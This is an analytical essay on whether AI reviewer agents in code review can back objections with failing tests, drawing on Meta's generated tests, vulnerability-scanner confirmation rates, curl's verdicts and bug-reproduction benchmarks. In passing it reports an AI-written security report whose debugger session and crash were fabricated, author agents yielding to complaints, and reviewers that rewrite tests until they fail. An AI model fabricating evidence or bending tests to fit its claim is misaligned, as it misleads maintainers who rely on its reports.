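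An author agent and a reviewer agent can make the same mistake even if they have separate permissions. Tao and colleagues caution that their two agents can misread a bug report in the same way, and in their main experiments both used the same base model. If the author and reviewer agents share a misreading, the code will pass the test, and none of the six steps will expose the mistake.

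## Does a failing test show that the code is wrong?

A failing test shows that the code's output doesn't match the output the test requires, and either the code or the test could be wrong. A reviewer agent that reports a nonexistent bug can also write a test that requires the wrong output, which correct code will fail every time.

Suppose a change adds a function that rounds amounts to whole units. The project rounds halves to the nearest even number, a convention that keeps rounding errors from piling up in one direction, so 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. A reviewer agent assumes the rule most people learn at school, that halves go up, and submits this test:

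```
def test_half_rounds_up():
    assert to_whole_units(2.5) == 3
```

The function correctly returns 2 but the test expects 3, so the test fails on every run, for exactly the reason the reviewer agent gave. If the change had replaced a function that rounded halves up, the test would also pass on the parent version, as it would for a real bug. Running the test repeatedly or on a clean copy of the code can't expose the mistake, so someone has to check where the expected value of 3 came from.

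Testers know this as the oracle problem. Running a program shows what it does, but the right answer has to come from somewhere else.

### Crashes and wrong answers

A program that crashes or writes outside its own memory is wrong whatever its purpose. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* uses the term *implicit oracle* for this kind of knowledge, which needs no specification. The *general oracle* is the program's true intended behaviour, which is often vague and may be unwritten, and even the people who work on the program may know only part of it. The rounding test depends on the general oracle, and its failure is a weak catch rather than a strong one because the code is right.

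Even an exception may not show that the code is wrong if it comes from a unit test, because the test calls an internal function directly and can pass it arguments that the rest of the program never would. For example, a function that averages a list might divide by zero when the list is empty. If every caller checks for an empty list first, the exception is real but no user can trigger it. A crash is much better evidence when it comes from a file or network message that a stranger could send to the finished program. Because of this difference, *PROBE* checks separately whether anything can reach the faulty code.

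### Meta's tests that are meant to fail

Meta has published the most detailed evidence on how often a failing test points to a real bug in a change. Every night, Meta's system picks the previous day's changes that look most likely to cause a severe failure and writes tests for them. It generates the tests in two ways and looks for ones that pass on the parent version and fail on the changed version.

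The "dodgy diff" method treats a proposed change (a *diff*, in Meta's terminology) as a bug. A language model writes tests that distinguish the changed version from its parent, without trying to infer what the change was for.

In the intent-aware method, a language model uses the code, title and summary of a change to infer what the author was trying to do, and lists ways the attempt could go wrong. The system plants each of those mistakes in a copy of the parent version and writes tests that pass on the parent but fail on the copy. It then runs the same tests on the real change. A failure suggests that the author may have made a similar mistake.

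Meta's engineers compared these methods with tests that other systems had written for other purposes:

| Source of the tests | Tests | Weak catches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests meant to pass on the change that failed instead | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% |
| Tests written for the parent version, with no knowledge of the change | 6,693 | 109 | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% |
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 6.4% |
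| All | 22,126 | 231 | 1.0% |

All 13,001 tests in the top row failed on the changed version, but only 29 passed on the parent. The others failed on both, which usually means the test is broken. Running tests on the parent version is therefore a very effective way to filter out bad ones, at least where the behaviour being tested existed before the change.

The intent-aware method found a weak catch in 7.9% of the changes for which it wrote tests, and the dodgy diff method found one in 4.0%. But a weak catch may only show that the author changed something on purpose. Engineers reviewed 600 weak catches by hand in October and November 2025, and nearly all were false positives.

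To reduce this work, Meta built automated assessors that score each weak catch from −1 (almost certainly false) to 1 (almost certainly a real bug). One assessor looks for fixed patterns in the test, the change and the log of the run. The others use language models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. These models are given the test, its failure, the change and the change's inferred purpose, and assess whether the author would find the new behaviour surprising. Discarding the catches that the language models scored lowest cut the human review load by about 70%.

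When the language models gave one of these lowest scores, they were right more than 98% of the time, but Meta's engineers point out that calling every test a false failure would have been about as accurate. The engineers believe that the cut lost no real bugs, but they have not shown it.

There is some evidence that the scores are meaningful. For tests from the dodgy diff method, the assessors reported likely bugs significantly more often in changes that engineers had abandoned, reverted or sent back than in changes they had accepted. This difference was not significant for the intent-aware tests. The pattern rules and the language models agreed no more often than expected by chance. Meta's engineers take this to mean that the two pick up different signals, though some of the disagreement could be noise.

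From mid-September to the end of October 2025, Meta took 41 promising cases to the engineers who had made the changes. **Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production.** For the other four bugs, the engineers added defensive code in two cases and abandoned the change in two. Eight out of 41 is 19.5%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 34%.

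This figure makes failing tests look more reliable than they are in one way. Humans had already picked the 41 cases as the best candidates, so the share of real bugs among unfiltered weak catches must be far lower than 19.5%. The 41 were also not drawn from the 231 in the table, most of which date from November, so dividing one number by the other would be meaningless.

The figure is unfair to the executable-evidence rule in another way. Meta's system had no prior complaint to support, and searched for any difference in behaviour that it could turn into a failure. A reviewer agent that has read the change, noticed a particular fault and then written a test for it has better reason to expect a bug. But a reviewer agent under pressure to find something could easily end up using the dodgy diff method, looking for whatever the change altered and calling it wrong.

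False alarms did little harm at Meta because of how the engineers reported them. They sent the author a short message rather than a test to debug. The message described the change in behaviour, for instance that an expression used to be true and is now false, and asked whether this was expected. An author who had intended the change could dismiss the message within a few minutes. It would be useful to add the same question to an agent's objection, but an author agent is a less dependable judge than the engineer who designed the change. It may know the change's purpose only from a short task description, and author agents tend to give in to complaints.

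### Why correct code fails tests

The engineers who read those 600 weak catches wrote down the patterns they kept seeing in false failures. The last column of this table applies the six-step check from the previous section to these patterns.

| Cause of the failure | Patterns at Meta | Would the check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | The test runner or a web server broke down | Usually, through repeated runs and the log |
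| The test's own supporting code | Broken mocks, wrong test data, undefined variables | Often, because the failure does not match the claim |
| Implementation details | Tests that count function calls, fix the order of key–value pairs, or inspect private methods | Rarely |
| Deliberate changes | A method now returns another type, or is an intentional placeholder | Only if the checker knows the purpose of the change |

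A *mock* stands in for part of a program, such as a payment service, during a test. At Meta, language models often built mocks incorrectly. The test then fails because the mock behaves differently from the real service, not because the code under review is wrong.

Tests of implementation details are harder to catch. For example, a change might let a function get the same answer with one database query instead of two. A test that expects two queries passes on the parent version, fails every time on the changed version, and matches the reviewer agent's accurate claim that "the second query is missing". But no user would call the change a bug, and restoring the query would make the program slower. A reviewer agent can avoid most such tests by testing only what a caller of the code can observe.

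Several of the false patterns involve exceptions. A method that has been declared but not yet written may raise an error on purpose, and a variable may be undefined because the change removed it. So the implicit oracle, which is almost always correct for a finished program under attack, is sometimes wrong in a unit test.

Meta's engineers also listed the signs that had made them suspect a real bug. Most are mismatches between what changed and what the author meant to change. If the stated purpose is to refactor code or remove dead code, any difference in behaviour is suspicious, because neither should alter what the program does. If the purpose is only to add logging, existing results should stay the same. A list that becomes empty, or a value that turns from true to false, is also suspicious when no edited line accounts for it.

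These signs started as the engineers' intuitions, and nobody has measured how well each one works. They still help a reviewer agent that takes its expected values from the parent version, because the stated purpose of the change shows whether the old behaviour was meant to stay. In the rounding example, a description like "speed up rounding" would support the reviewer's test, while "round halves to even" would refute it.

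### Security reports that come with reproducers

Reports from some recent security scanners have been correct far more often. Anthropic's OSS Scanner looks for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that sign up for it, and sends the maintainers reports that no human has checked. Each report explains how to reproduce the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company skips the human check because its models had produced more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and people had managed to review only about 6,000.

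*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from an assessment before the scanner's launch. Penetration testers (security specialists who attack systems with permission) assessed 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version, across 48 projects. **Of the 97 findings, 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid.** By that count, 99% were real, compared with about 20% of the cases that Meta took to its engineers.

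Results were similar for a larger set of findings from Claude models. Anthropic's dashboard (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2%. The firms reproduce each issue during review. They had not reviewed most of the 37,966 candidates, and they gave priority to the severe ones. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis about a vulnerability, so the unreviewed majority may well contain more mistakes.

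In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck is sceptical of the 94.2%. By its count, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, while the confirmation rate went up. The confirmed findings include duplicates, as well as real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. This is a good reason to doubt that 94% of the reports are useful, but a weaker reason to think that the bugs aren't real, since two reports of the same bug can both be accurate.

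Reviewers confirm reported bugs much more often than the severity ratings assigned to them. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, by May 2026 reviewers had examined 1,752 findings rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, then judged a batch of reports for themselves. In early November 2026, OSS Scanner sent them 45 alleged vulnerabilities with reproducers. The scanner had rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

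| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The maintainers found that 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified something wrong with the code, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves, but whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone depends on how people use the program and what an attacker can control. Curl had also recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability, so the 11% would probably have been higher a year earlier. Stenberg adds that many of the bugs were theoretical and that no user had ever run into them.

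The completely wrong report is a clear example of the oracle problem. It treated curl's correct behaviour as the flaw and a worse behaviour as the fix. If the maintainers had applied the suggested change, they would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. An author agent told to make every reviewer's test pass might have applied it.

Evidence from a run is also worthless if the run never took place. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a talk, examines an AI-written report from an earlier period that included a debugger session and the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of a crash. The crash never happened, the function named as its cause did not exist, and the debugger session and register contents were made up. A neutral runner would have rejected the report in seconds, whereas a human had to read it first.

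### Does the type of oracle explain the contrast?

An obvious explanation for the gap between Meta's 20% and Anthropic's 99% is that Anthropic's scanner could often rely on the implicit oracle, while Meta's tests could not because they were designed to detect changes in ordinary behaviour.

The published vulnerabilities give this some support. About seven in ten of the CVE records (entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities) that Anthropic lists concern memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Tools can detect these errors while a program runs, and maintainers will rarely argue that one was intended.

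About a quarter of the records describe logic flaws, which need not cause a crash. In the chat server Rocket.Chat, for example, anyone could skip the login and gain an administrator's permissions. Nobody needs a specification to know that this is wrong. It may therefore be better to classify failures by whether anyone could reasonably defend the observed behaviour. Nobody could defend letting strangers become administrators or a program overwriting its own memory, but people could reasonably defend different rounding conventions. Anthropic does not publish confirmation rates by type of flaw, so readers cannot check whether reports of memory errors are confirmed more often than others.

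The two sets of results also differ in ways that have nothing to do with oracles:

- The models are different. Meta's figures date from autumn 2025, and Anthropic describes the ones behind its scanner as its strongest models a year later.
- The penetration testers saw only findings of high or critical severity. Meta selected risky changes, which need not contain any bug at all.
- Penetration testers working on Anthropic's assessment judged the 97 findings. Meta asked the authors of the code, who know best what they intended but may be reluctant to admit a mistake.
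- The scanner searched entire programs, where bugs had been accumulating for years, and could report the best of what it found. Meta's system had to look for a bug in one recent change, and most changes contain none.

Nearly all the curl reports were of low severity, and the project's own maintainers judged them, yet 91% described something wrong with the code. So neither the severity filter nor the choice of judges can account for most of the gap. The model, the type of oracle and the number of bugs available to find could each still explain it, and the published figures aren't enough to show which do. I expect the number of bugs to matter a great deal, and the arithmetic below shows why.

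A pull request review resembles Meta's situation in that it concerns one recent change and many of the objections depend on the general oracle. It resembles the scanner's in that the reviewer agent starts from a specific claim. The 99% figure is therefore a poor forecast for ordinary code review, and the 20% figure may be too pessimistic.

### What the rule gains and loses

Measuring how much the rule helps would require a direct comparison of the same reviewer with and without it, and no such comparison appears to exist for these security scanners either.

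*Xint's False Positive Rate* (Leano, 2026) comes close to showing what happens when someone tests the claims of a single system, the commercial scanner Xint. The company's researchers try to build a working demonstration of each of the most severe findings, usually in 15 to 20 minutes. They succeeded for 14 of 17 critical findings in the encryption library OpenSSL, 17 of 21 in Ghostscript, which processes documents for printing, and 21 of 27 in the database Postgres. The total was 52 of 65, or 80%.

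These are a vendor's own figures. Leano also counts every finding without a working demonstration as false, though some of the 13 failures may have been real bugs that were hard to trigger. The study therefore cannot show whether the rule rejected any correct findings.

Without an experiment, a worked example can at least show which numbers matter. **The inputs here are illustrative, not taken from any study.** Suppose that reviewer agents raise 100 objections, of which 40 are right, each about a different defect. They write a valid failing test for 60% of the right objections. They also write a failing test for 10% of the wrong ones, because they have misread what the code should do. The rule then keeps 24 right objections and 6 wrong ones. Precision doubles from 40% to 80%, but the rule also discards right objections about 16 real defects.

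If the changes contained 50 real defects in all, recall would fall from 80% to 48%.

Everything hinges on how often a wrong objection gets a failing test:

| Wrong objections that get a failing test | Right objections kept | Wrong objections kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| 30% | 24 | 18 | 57% |
| 50% | 24 | 30 | 44% |
| 60% | 24 | 36 | 40% |

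If 50% of wrong objections get a failing test, the rule still loses 16 defects but raises precision by only four points. At 60%, right and wrong objections are equally likely to get a test, so the rule does no better than discarding objections at random.

Let *r* be the share of objections that are right, *s* the chance that a right objection gets a failing test, and *w* the chance that a wrong one does. Then

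precision = *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*w*)

Suppose 40% of objections are right before the rule, which is odds of 2 to 3. The rule multiplies those odds by *s*/*w*, where *s* is the share of right objections that come with a failing test and *w* is the share of wrong objections that do. If *s* is 60% and *w* is 10%, the odds rise sixfold to 4 to 1, so 80% of the remaining objections are right. If *w* is 50% instead, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2.

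Precision depends just as much on the share of objections that are right before any test is written. If 90 of the 100 objections were right, the rule with *w* at 10% would keep 54 right objections and one wrong one, for a precision of 98%. If only 10 were right, the rule with equally good tests would keep 6 right and 9 wrong, for a precision of 40%. A system that searches thousands of mostly sound changes for anything that fails, as Meta's did, starts with a far lower share than either, so most of its failing tests will be false alarms even if its tests are decent.

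With *w* at 10%, the rule removes 54 false objections and loses 16 real defects. Ignoring the work of writing the tests, it reduces total harm if a missed defect does less than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false objection (54/16). With *w* at 50%, it removes only 30 false objections, and the limit drops to about 1.9. A defect that takes down a payment system does many times more harm than a needless edit, so for code like that the rule would do more harm than good at either setting if objections without a failing test were discarded.

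Nobody has measured *w* for reviewer agents. It may have been fairly low for the models in Jin and Chen's experiment, because their false rejections were often too vague to turn into a test. It is probably much higher for the newer reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested, which backed nearly all their rejections with something concrete. But few of those rejections were false, so *r* was high too.

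The value of *s* is also uncertain, because agents differ widely in how often they can write a test for a real bug.

A team can lower *w* without waiting for better models. The checker can look up the source that the reviewer agent cites for its expected value, and return the test if the source does not support that value. This would have stopped the rounding test if the project had written down its convention. It would also stop some good tests, because much correct behaviour is not written down. If the extra check lowers *w* from 50% to 10% but also rejects four of the 24 valid tests, the rule keeps 20 right objections and 6 wrong ones, and precision rises from 44% to 77%.

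## How often can a reviewer write the test when the bug is real?

A recent agent built on a small model can write a working test for about 70% of the bugs in a standard benchmark when given a person's written description of each bug. There appears to be no such figure for reviewer agents, which have to identify the suspected bug themselves. Their success rate matters because the strict version of the rule discards every real defect that a reviewer agent finds but can't write a failing test for.

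### From a bug report to a failing test

A bug in Django shows how an agent gets from a report to a test. Django can save a short message and show it to the user on the next page, and each message can carry extra tags. If the tags were an empty string, Django turned them into `None`, Python's value for "nothing here", when it saved and reloaded the message. Pages that searched the tags for a word then raised an error. *ReProAgent* describes an agent that reproduced this bug in four stages:

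1. **Locate the fault.** The agent searches the project for names and error messages from the report, follows calls from file to file, and ranks the suspicious places.
2. **Explain it.** The line `if obj.extra_tags:` treats an empty string as false, so Django leaves the tags out when it saves the message. On reloading, it fills the gap with `None`.
3. **Plan the test.** The agent decides on the setup, the smallest input that triggers the fault, and the assertion. Here, an empty string must come back as an empty string.
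4. **Run and revise.** The agent writes the test, runs it and revises it until it fails in a way that matches the report, for up to 20 rounds.

Planning the test separately helps because models that go straight from a report to test code often omit part of the setup. The tool from Nashid and colleagues and an older tool, LIBRO, both failed on this bug.

### Writing a passing test first

AssertFlip, a tool from the University of Waterloo, starts with a test that passes. Its designers had noticed that language models are better at writing valid passing tests than failing ones. The tool therefore asks for a test that describes the faulty behaviour as if it were correct. For the Django bug, that test could look like this:

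```
def test_empty_tags():
    message = Message(10, "Saved", extra_tags="")
    text = MessageEncoder().encode(message)
    copy = MessageDecoder().decode(text)
    assert copy.extra_tags is None
```

If this passes on the faulty code, the imports, the setup and the calls all work, and the alleged behaviour really occurs. AssertFlip then inverts the assertion:

```
    assert copy.extra_tags is not None
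```

The test now fails, and the disputed value is the only possible reason. A language model then reviews the result.

The inverted assertion only checks that the result isn't the wrong value, so a bad repair that returned the string "None" would pass. A careful agent would replace the last line with `assert copy.extra_tags == ""`, which checks for the right value.

This method is riskier when nobody has confirmed the bug, because an agent can also write a passing test for correct behaviour and then invert it. In the earlier rounding example, the passing test would check that 2.5 becomes 2, and the inverted test would fail on correct code. AssertFlip avoids this problem only because it starts from a person's report that the behaviour is wrong.

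The first half of the method is still useful in review. If a reviewer agent claims that a function crashes on an empty list, it can write a test that expects the crash. If that test doesn't pass, the claim is probably false, and the reviewer can drop it before anyone else reads it.

### Success rates on SWT-Bench

SWT-Bench, from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar AI, tests agents on issues that users reported to real Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the repair. It succeeds if at least one of its tests is fail-to-pass and none of them fails on the repaired code. Results on Lite, a smaller subset for quick experiments, have improved a great deal:

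| Tool | Model | Issues reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | GPT-4 | 3.6% |
| LIBRO | GPT-4 | 14.1% |
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.3% |
| AssertFlip | GPT-4o | 38.0% |
| e-Otter++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.5% |
| ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | 58.4% |

Rates are higher on Verified, a subset that people checked for clear descriptions. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.5% for AssertFlip and 62.4% for OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, with GPT-5-mini. ReProAgent reached 70.3% with the same model, at an average cost of 14 cents per issue. Its success rate also varied by model, from 50% with GLM-4.6 to 64% with GPT-5-mini, averaged over Lite and Verified.

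Mistral AI's DevstralTestGen, which uses the model Devstral 2, leads the SWT-Bench leaderboard by a wide margin, with a rate of 89.1%. It appears to belong to a separate group of tools that write stand-alone scripts instead of adding tests to the project's own suite. A reviewer agent could do the same, and its scripts would satisfy the executable-evidence rule. If stand-alone scripts are much easier to write, a team that insists on tests in the project's own format may be losing real objections unnecessarily.

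At the start of 2025, agents did much worse. In *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested an agent called BRT Agent on 80 bugs from Google's internal tracker. It produced a plausible test for 28% of them, compared with 10% for LIBRO. These figures aren't directly comparable with SWT-Bench, which uses different bugs, but much of the improvement since then comes from better models. When Filippelli and colleagues compared two generations of small OpenAI models in OpenHands, GPT-4o-mini produced 16 working tests and GPT-5-mini produced 282.

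Even GPT-5-mini is well behind the best current models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had repaired 97% of the benchmark's issues by September 2026. SWE-bench and SWT-Bench use the same projects and issues, so the strongest models can probably write tests for more than 70% of them. It is hard to guess how many more, because the SWT-Bench paper found that the issues that are hard to repair are not the ones that are hard to reproduce.

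### Why attempts fail

Filippelli and colleagues examined 435 tests that had failed to reproduce a bug. The tests came from AssertFlip and OpenHands, each running GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Two people labelled every failure, and a third settled disagreements. Since GPT-4o-mini made many errors that newer models avoid, the last column shows GPT-5-mini alone:

| Class | What went wrong | All 435 failures | The 227 from GPT-5-mini |
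|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical failure | The test did not start, used a library wrongly, or expected another output format | 59% | 53% |
| Misimplementation | The test used the wrong input, checked the wrong thing, or never triggered the bug | 36% | 40% |
| Requirement misunderstanding | The agent misread the report or overlooked an edge case | 4% | 7% |

Most failures had little to do with understanding the bug. In 120 of the 435 cases, an error in the test environment stopped the test from running, for example because the installed test program did not recognise a command option. Another 101 tests used a library wrongly. One was supposed to load data into a database table but never created the table.

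A reviewer agent could recover from many of these mistakes, because it can see in the log what happened. A wrong assertion is harder to notice. In one bug, a function in the astronomy library Astropy crashed with an `IndexError`. The agent wrote a test that expected an empty list, but the repaired function may also return a list of file formats. The test would fail on the faulty code because of the real crash, but it also failed on the repaired code because it expected the wrong list.

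A test with a wrong assertion would look like a success in a review, because the objection is right and only the test is wrong. Wrong assertions made up 33 of GPT-5-mini's 227 failures. A team that counts the objections that come with a failing test will therefore overestimate how often its reviewer agent can write a valid test.

With GPT-5-mini, 218 of AssertFlip's 263 tests (83%) reproduced the bug, compared with 282 of OpenHands's 464 (61%). Under the executable-evidence rule, the OpenHands approach would therefore save more real objections but leave more bad tests for the checker to catch.

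Filippelli and colleagues then retried 11 of the failures with a sentence added to each bug report. For the Astropy bug, they told the agent to make sure its assertions covered all possible file formats. Seven of the 11 new tests worked, including all five where the problem had been a wrong assertion or a faulty mock, but only two of the six with library mistakes. The hints were written by people who had already seen each failure, so we shouldn't expect the same gain from a reviewer agent working alone. Still, the results suggest that agents often fail to write a valid test because they lack a piece of information.

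### Starting from a suspicion

A bug report gives an agent a lot of help. The Django report named the class at fault, described the mistaken check and listed commands that reproduced the problem. ReProAgent's finished test closely follows those commands. A reviewer agent has no such report, so it has to think of the empty string on its own and then decide whether turning it into `None` is a bug or a harmless simplification.

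Agents seem to reproduce far more bugs when the issue is clearly described. OpenHands with GPT-5-mini reproduced 62.4% of the issues in Verified but only 38.0% of those in Lite, which was not filtered for clear descriptions. Different teams ran the two tests, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

SWT-Bench also leaves out untestable bugs, because each of its issues comes from a pull request in which developers fixed the problem and added tests for the fix. A reviewer agent may find a real bug for which no working test can be written.

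The benchmark agent can also assume that the bug is real, so it should try again when its test passes. For a reviewer agent, a passing test might mean that the test is poor or that the suspicion was wrong. If the reviewer gives up after one attempt, it will lose real defects. More attempts increase the share of right objections that get a failing test, but also the share of wrong ones, because a reviewer that keeps rewriting a test until it fails will eventually demand the wrong behaviour from correct code.

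Reviewers have some advantages too. The change is usually a small part of the program, so there is less code to search. If a reviewer agent objects to the line `if obj.extra_tags:` because an empty string counts as false, it already has the input for its test. Reviewers can also choose to raise only the objections they can demonstrate.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) tested models in a position closer to a reviewer's. Its benchmark, REFUTE, gave them programming-contest problems with wrong solutions and asked for an input on which each solution would fail. Even with the ability to run code, OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded for fewer than 9% of the solutions, although its contest rating suggested that it could solve up to 48% of the problems itself. The result shows that a model can write correct code and still be unable to find an input that breaks somebody else's incorrect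 code, though o3-mini is now so old that the 9% figure is mainly of historical interest.

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a newer paper by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes an agent that looks for bugs without starting from a bug report. The agent reads a piece of code and its documentation, works out rules that the code should always obey, and writes property-based tests, which generate many inputs and look for one that breaks a rule. For a sorting function, the rule might be that no number in the result is larger than the next.

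The agent considers whether the code or the test is wrong before it reports a failure, and whether a passing test checked anything. In one run, it noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed errors. Without the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, ran on more than 100 popular Python packages and produced 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues selected 50 and judged 56% of them to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. When Opus 4.1 scored all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

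One real bug was in NumPy, a library for numerical computing. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which that distribution never produces. The agent based its test on this mathematical rule. The agent also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter returned some dates that were not Sundays, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use a different calendar.

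These figures measure how many of the agent's reports were right. The executable-evidence rule depends on a different number, which is how many real bugs the agent noticed but failed to demonstrate. Still, the figures show that an agent can turn its own suspicion into a valid failing test in unfamiliar code, at least when it has a general rule to test against.

For newer reviewer agents, noticing the bug may be harder than writing the test. The ones that Shen and colleagues tested backed nearly all their rejections with something concrete, but they also accepted many wrong patches. Requiring a failing test doesn't help with bugs that the reviewer never suspects.

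### When no failing input turns up

A reviewer agent that fails to produce a test may have been wrong about the bug, or it may simply not have found the right input. The earlier invented example can show how often each is true. It had 100 objections, of which 40 were right, and 50 real defects in all. Suppose again that 10% of the wrong objections get a failing test:

| Right objections that get a valid test | Precision | Recall | Discarded objections that were right |
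|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 75% | 36% | 29% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 23% |
| 70% | 82% | 56% | 18% |
| 90% | 86% | 72% | 7% |

A reviewer's skill at writing tests has little effect on precision here but a large effect on recall. It also affects how likely an objection without a test is to be false. If the reviewer can write a test for 90% of real bugs, an objection without one is probably false. If it can do so for only 45%, nearly three in ten of the objections discarded for lacking a test describe a real defect.

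The same problem affects automated searches that try far more inputs than a reviewer agent would. Suppose a bug appears on a share *f* of all possible inputs. The chance that *n* random inputs all miss it is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If one input in 10,000 triggers the bug, 1,000 random inputs have a 90% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of finding it requires about 30,000 inputs. If the program that generates the inputs never produces the kind of input that triggers the bug, such as an empty list, more runs won't find it.

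Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property on every possible input, can expose bugs that a long search has missed. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and, in the process, found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

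All of these libraries had been through fuzzing, which runs software on generated inputs to find crashes. According to a Russian-language summary, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude turned the existing fuzzing tests into precise statements to prove, namely that the program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, made the program write past the end of a buffer on certain inputs.

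The hundreds of bugs that fuzzing missed show that a program can still crash on some input after a great deal of automated testing. We can't use that count to work out what share of bugs fuzzing misses, because developers had presumably already fixed many that it found.

A proof attempt can expose such bugs because it has to cover every case. In *Formalizing CPython*, for example, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate parts of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into a language for machine-checked proofs. The work led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash CPython or corrupt its memory when it runs ordinary Python code.

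Andrews and Zhang explain that anyone writing a proof must specify what a function does in odd situations, such as when an object changes a dictionary while being looked up in it. Few people would think to test that case, and a random generator is unlikely to produce it.

A full proof would be excessive for most pull requests. According to OpenNET, the proofs for one program of 18,000 machine instructions ran to about 600,000 lines. They also ruled out only crashes and memory errors, so a program that calculated the wrong price could still have passed. But when a test passes unexpectedly, a reviewer agent can use the approach on a small scale by listing the kinds of input the function accepts and trying to explain why the code is right for each. If it can't explain one, it has a better idea of what to test next.

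## Which review comments cannot be turned into a test?

Some review comments cannot be turned into a failing test because no input makes the code fail. If a reviewer complains that a class is in the wrong place or that a variable has a confusing name, the code may already return the right result for every input. Human reviewers make more comments like these, about design, maintainability, documentation and naming, than about bugs.

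### From 1,313 comments to 42 behavioural tests

The best evidence on how many comments can become tests comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose benchmark, c-CRAB, includes the keyboard example. They started with 1,313 comments that people had written on 671 pull requests, and narrowed them down in three steps:

| Step | Comments left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Collect human review comments | 1,313 | 100% |
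| Keep those that a model judged specific and verifiable | 595 | 45% |
| Keep those for which a model wrote a test that failed before the fix and passed after it | 481 | 37% |
| Keep those that led a coding agent to a revision that passed the test | 234 | 18% |

GPT-5.2 filtered the comments, using a prompt the researchers had refined on 100 comments they labelled by hand, and wrote the tests. In the last step, Claude Code revised the code after reading the human comment but not the test.

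About four in five of the specific comments became tests, but most of these tests never run the code that the comment is about. Of the final 234 tests, only 42 (17.9%) are behavioural, meaning that they call the code with chosen inputs and check what it does. The other 192 (82.1%) are structural tests, which search the source text for a pattern or inspect the interface, for example to see whether a function has a particular parameter. This makes the four-in-five figure less promising for the executable-evidence rule, because only a behavioural test can make the code fail in a run.

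The 42 behavioural tests are 3.2% of the original comments, but that is not an estimate of how many review comments could be turned into tests. The first filter removed thanks, praise and questions along with real concerns that no test could settle, and the totals don't separate the two. The last step removed another 247 comments. Some of these may have been removed because the comment was too vague, the coding agent failed, or the test required a fix that the comment didn't mention.

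The test writer could also see the developers' fix, which probably made tests easier to write. It may have made more of them structural, since a model that can see the repaired line can write a test that searches the code for it.

### A test that accepts only one fix

One structural test comes from PostHog, an open-source analytics product built with Django. A change added a setting that stores a list of column names in a `CharField` of at most 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit, and warned that three 60-character names would use up the space. Claude Code also objected to the limit when it reviewed the change, but suggested raising it to 400, as in a similar setting, or documenting it.

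The test checks that the source contains `TextField`, so code with a limit of 400 fails. Zhang and colleagues see this as a strength because the test captures exactly what the human reviewer wanted. That makes sense in a benchmark that measures agreement with human reviewers, but the test is weak evidence of a defect because it rejects every other way of making room for longer names.

Behavioural tests would have brought out the real disagreement. In Django, the limit applies to each name separately, so the results should be:

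| Test | Limit of 200 | Limit of 400 | `TextField` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save three 60-character names | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Save one 300-character name | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Save one 1,000-character name | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Search the source for `TextField` | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A reviewer agent required to run the human reviewer's example would have found that it does not fail. A 300-character name does fail, and either fix makes it work. Whether a 1,000-character name has to work depends on what PostHog's users need. If it does, the author must remove the limit or raise it a long way to pass the third test, but can choose which.

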